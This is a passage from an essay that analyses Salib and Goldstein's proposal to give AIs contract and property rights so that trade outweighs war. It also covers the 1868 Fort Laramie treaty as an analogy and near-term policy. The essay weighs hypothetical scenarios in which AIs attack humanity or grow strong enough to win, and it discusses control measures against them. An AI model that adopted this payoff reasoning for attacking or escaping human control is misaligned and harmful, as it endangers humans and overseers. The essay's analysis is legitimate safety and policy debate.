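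A contract between humans and AIs not to attack each other would not help, because if either side broke it, no court would be left to enforce it and perhaps no one would be left to sue. The shared minimum of non-coercion and protected human survival is a promise of this kind, so signing it would give AIs no additional reason to keep it.

Salib and Goldstein also doubt that humans could secure peace by promising not to delete AIs. Whatever AIs gain from such a promise, humans lose, so AIs would expect humans to withdraw it. Humans also can't always make the promise generous enough. Suppose an unopposed attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. To stop the AIs from fighting back, humans would have to transfer at least 1,000 to them, leaving humans with 2,999 at most. Humans would prefer to leave the AIs alone and get 3,000. The same objection applies in reverse to land that AIs set aside for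 humans, because the AIs would keep giving up something and get nothing back. This objection weakens as AIs expand into space.

Trade is different because both sides gain from it. Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, which companies already have. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked, and a court could enforce the deal. In their model, each exchange is worth only 3 to each side, but trade can continue, while an attack can happen only once. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it could have gained by attacking.

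| After AIs have rights | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs trade | 0 / 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Peace is now the best outcome for both, but it still requires trust, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack as well. Suppose that lasting trade is worth *V* to the AIs and that they think humans will trade with probability *p*. Trading is worth *pV* on average, and attacking is worth 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*). Trading is the better choice if

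*p* > 1,000 / (*V* − 4,000)

If *V* is 5,001, the AIs have to be 99.9 per cent sure that humans mean to trade. That threshold falls to 50 per cent if *V* is 6,000 and to 10 per cent if it is 14,000. Peace is therefore much safer when trade is worth far more than war, as Salib and Goldstein expect it to be.

They leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and suggest that including it would generally just raise the number of exchanges needed. That is too optimistic. If an AI values each exchange at a fraction *δ* of the one before, trading for ever is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), which exceeds the 5,000 from attacking an unsuspecting humanity only if *δ* is above 0.9994. A slightly less patient AI would do better to attack, however long trade could last. Similarly, if humans might become useless to AIs, trade is worth more than attacking only if the chance of this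 is below one in 1,667 at each exchange.

A known end date would be even worse. Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation depends on neither side knowing which exchange will be the last. If everyone knew that humans would have nothing to sell after 2060, each side would plan to attack in 2060. Each would then want to attack a little before the other, and repeating this reasoning could move the planned attack all the way back to the present.

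Their argument can also fail in several other ways.

- AIs may have nothing to gain from trade. If they are short of computer chips, they can gain by hiring humans, who don't need advanced chips to live. If they are short of energy, they have a reason to take it all and "let humans starve in the dark".
- AIs may be strong enough to win at almost no cost. Rights would then make no difference.
- AIs may become that strong during the peace, partly by using the wealth that their rights let them collect. Humans would have exchanged an early war that they might have won for a later one that they would lose.

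If the limit on waste heat restricted how much energy everyone on Earth could use, AIs might be short of energy, and humans would be competing with them for it. The limit would avoid this only if AIs had enough room to expand in space.

Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights to stop AIs from becoming too strong. AIs could not improve their own abilities without human oversight, buy weapons or copy themselves freely, and regulators could inspect what they did with their computers. An AI with money and contracts would have something to lose, so courts could punish it. Humans could also build a system to destroy advanced chip factories if AIs attacked. Losing the factories would hurt AIs much more than people. Liberal successionists might object that no human would accept a law against educating herself without permission. They would have to choose between full freedom for AIs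 and restrictions that make peace more likely.

The evidence that trade discourages war comes from humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. In all these cases, both groups needed food, land and safety in roughly the same way, so the results are only weak evidence about AIs.

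Even if the model is right, it explains why AIs would spare humanity, not why they would protect each human. Marek has nothing to sell, so AIs lose no trade if he starves, and the property rights that keep the peace also allow an AI company to buy his building. The trade argument therefore supports the no-killing clause best, the no-displacement clause somewhat, and the continuation clause hardly at all.

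Rawls would call this peace a modus vivendi, which he thought inherently unstable, because each side keeps it only while it benefits from doing so. Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, revises Rawls's account of self-interest and argues that we should take seriously its capacity to make people moderate their demands. A truce based on trade may well be more stable than Rawls believed, but it could still last only as long as trading with humans was worthwhile.

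### The Black Hills

The 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie shows how a promise can fail when the balance of power shifts. After Lakota fighters and their allies had spent two years attacking army forts along a trail through their hunting grounds, the United States agreed to abandon the forts. It also set aside the western half of what is now South Dakota, including the Black Hills, for the "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation" of the Lakota and other Sioux. Any later sale of the land would require the signatures of three-quarters of the adult men.

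In 1874 an army expedition found gold in the Black Hills. Soldiers at first removed some of the miners who rushed in, but late in 1875 President Ulysses Grant quietly decided that the army would stop keeping them out, and war followed. In August 1876 Congress resolved to provide no more food to the Sioux until they gave up the hills. Many of them depended on government rations because the bison were disappearing. Only about a tenth of the adult men signed the agreement to give up the hills, but Congress took the land anyway in 1877.

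The Sioux could not sue until Congress passed a special law in 1920. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed them compensation, which came to more than $100 million with interest. They have refused the money because they want the Black Hills back, and the fund has since grown to more than $1 billion.

The treaty had features that people would want in an agreement with AIs, including a clear boundary, a strict consent rule and, eventually, a court that took the promise seriously. These protections failed because one side interpreted the terms, enforced them and supplied the other side's food. The dependence on rations is the most worrying part for the continuation clause, because whoever pays a guaranteed income can threaten to stop paying it.

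Under a treaty of 1794, the United States still sends cloth every year to the Haudenosaunee, a confederacy of nations in what is now New York State. But in the 1960s it broke the same treaty by building a dam that flooded about ten thousand acres of land belonging to the Seneca, one of those nations. It kept a promise that required little of it but broke one that stood in the way of something it wanted. This gives some support to the hope that AIs would spare the Earth once it was a tiny part of what they had, but much less to any hope about the early decades, when it would be a larger part. One broken treaty can't show how often strong parties break their word, and this one is famous because the breach was so blatant.

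Some differences make the AI case less promising than the Lakota one, and others make it more promising. The United States had at least signed the treaty, whereas the AIs that would have to keep the shared minimum would have signed nothing. But people can still decide which AIs to build and what to train them to care about, while the Lakota had no say in what American settlers were like. AIs could also eventually get metal and sunlight elsewhere, but settlers had nowhere else to find the gold of the Black Hills.

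### What the camps could support now

As long as humans can still stop the AIs they build, rules about AI apply to people and companies, and ordinary courts can enforce them. Policies for this period don't require either camp to trust an AI.

Both camps have reason to slow the race to build superintelligence. Faggella, who hopes for a worthy successor, has called for international coordination because he thinks companies and countries racing one another are unlikely to produce one. Humanists can support such coordination because it would postpone or prevent a takeover. Successionists who care about valuable experience also have reason to avoid rushing to build an AI that might feel nothing. But Sutton distrusts centralised control and Verdon wants to go faster, so some prominent successionists would probably stay out of an agreement.

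Supporters of such a treaty would disagree about when to lift the limits. They could still agree on conditions that everyone considers necessary, even if some think more are needed.

- Researchers can tell whether an AI would keep its commitments when nobody could punish it for breaking them.
- Researchers have good evidence about whether the AI has experiences of its own.
- The law already protects the homes and incomes of people who want to stay human.
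- The public has agreed, through elections or referendums, to what comes next.

Faggella might consider these conditions sufficient, but a humanist who demands permanent human control never would. They could put off that disagreement for years, since nobody can yet meet the first two conditions.

Governments could meet the third condition without waiting for a treaty. They could protect occupants against new owners, exempt modest homes from land taxes and reserve a share of national income for citizens. Successionists would give up little by supporting these laws now, and even humanists who refuse to sign the shared minimum could support them.

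Rights for AIs would be much harder to agree on. Salib and Goldstein would rather grant contract and property rights too early than too late, but they accept that these rights might be very hard to withdraw. Most Americans in the Blue Rose poll opposed legal rights for AI. A company could start smaller by promising an AI computing time for its own projects in return for honest work, with an independent trustee to make sure the company delivered. The AI's good behaviour would prove little about how it would act with more power. But the company would show later AIs that humans keep their promises, and in Salib and Goldstein's model, AIs that expect humans to keep the peace have less reason to attack.
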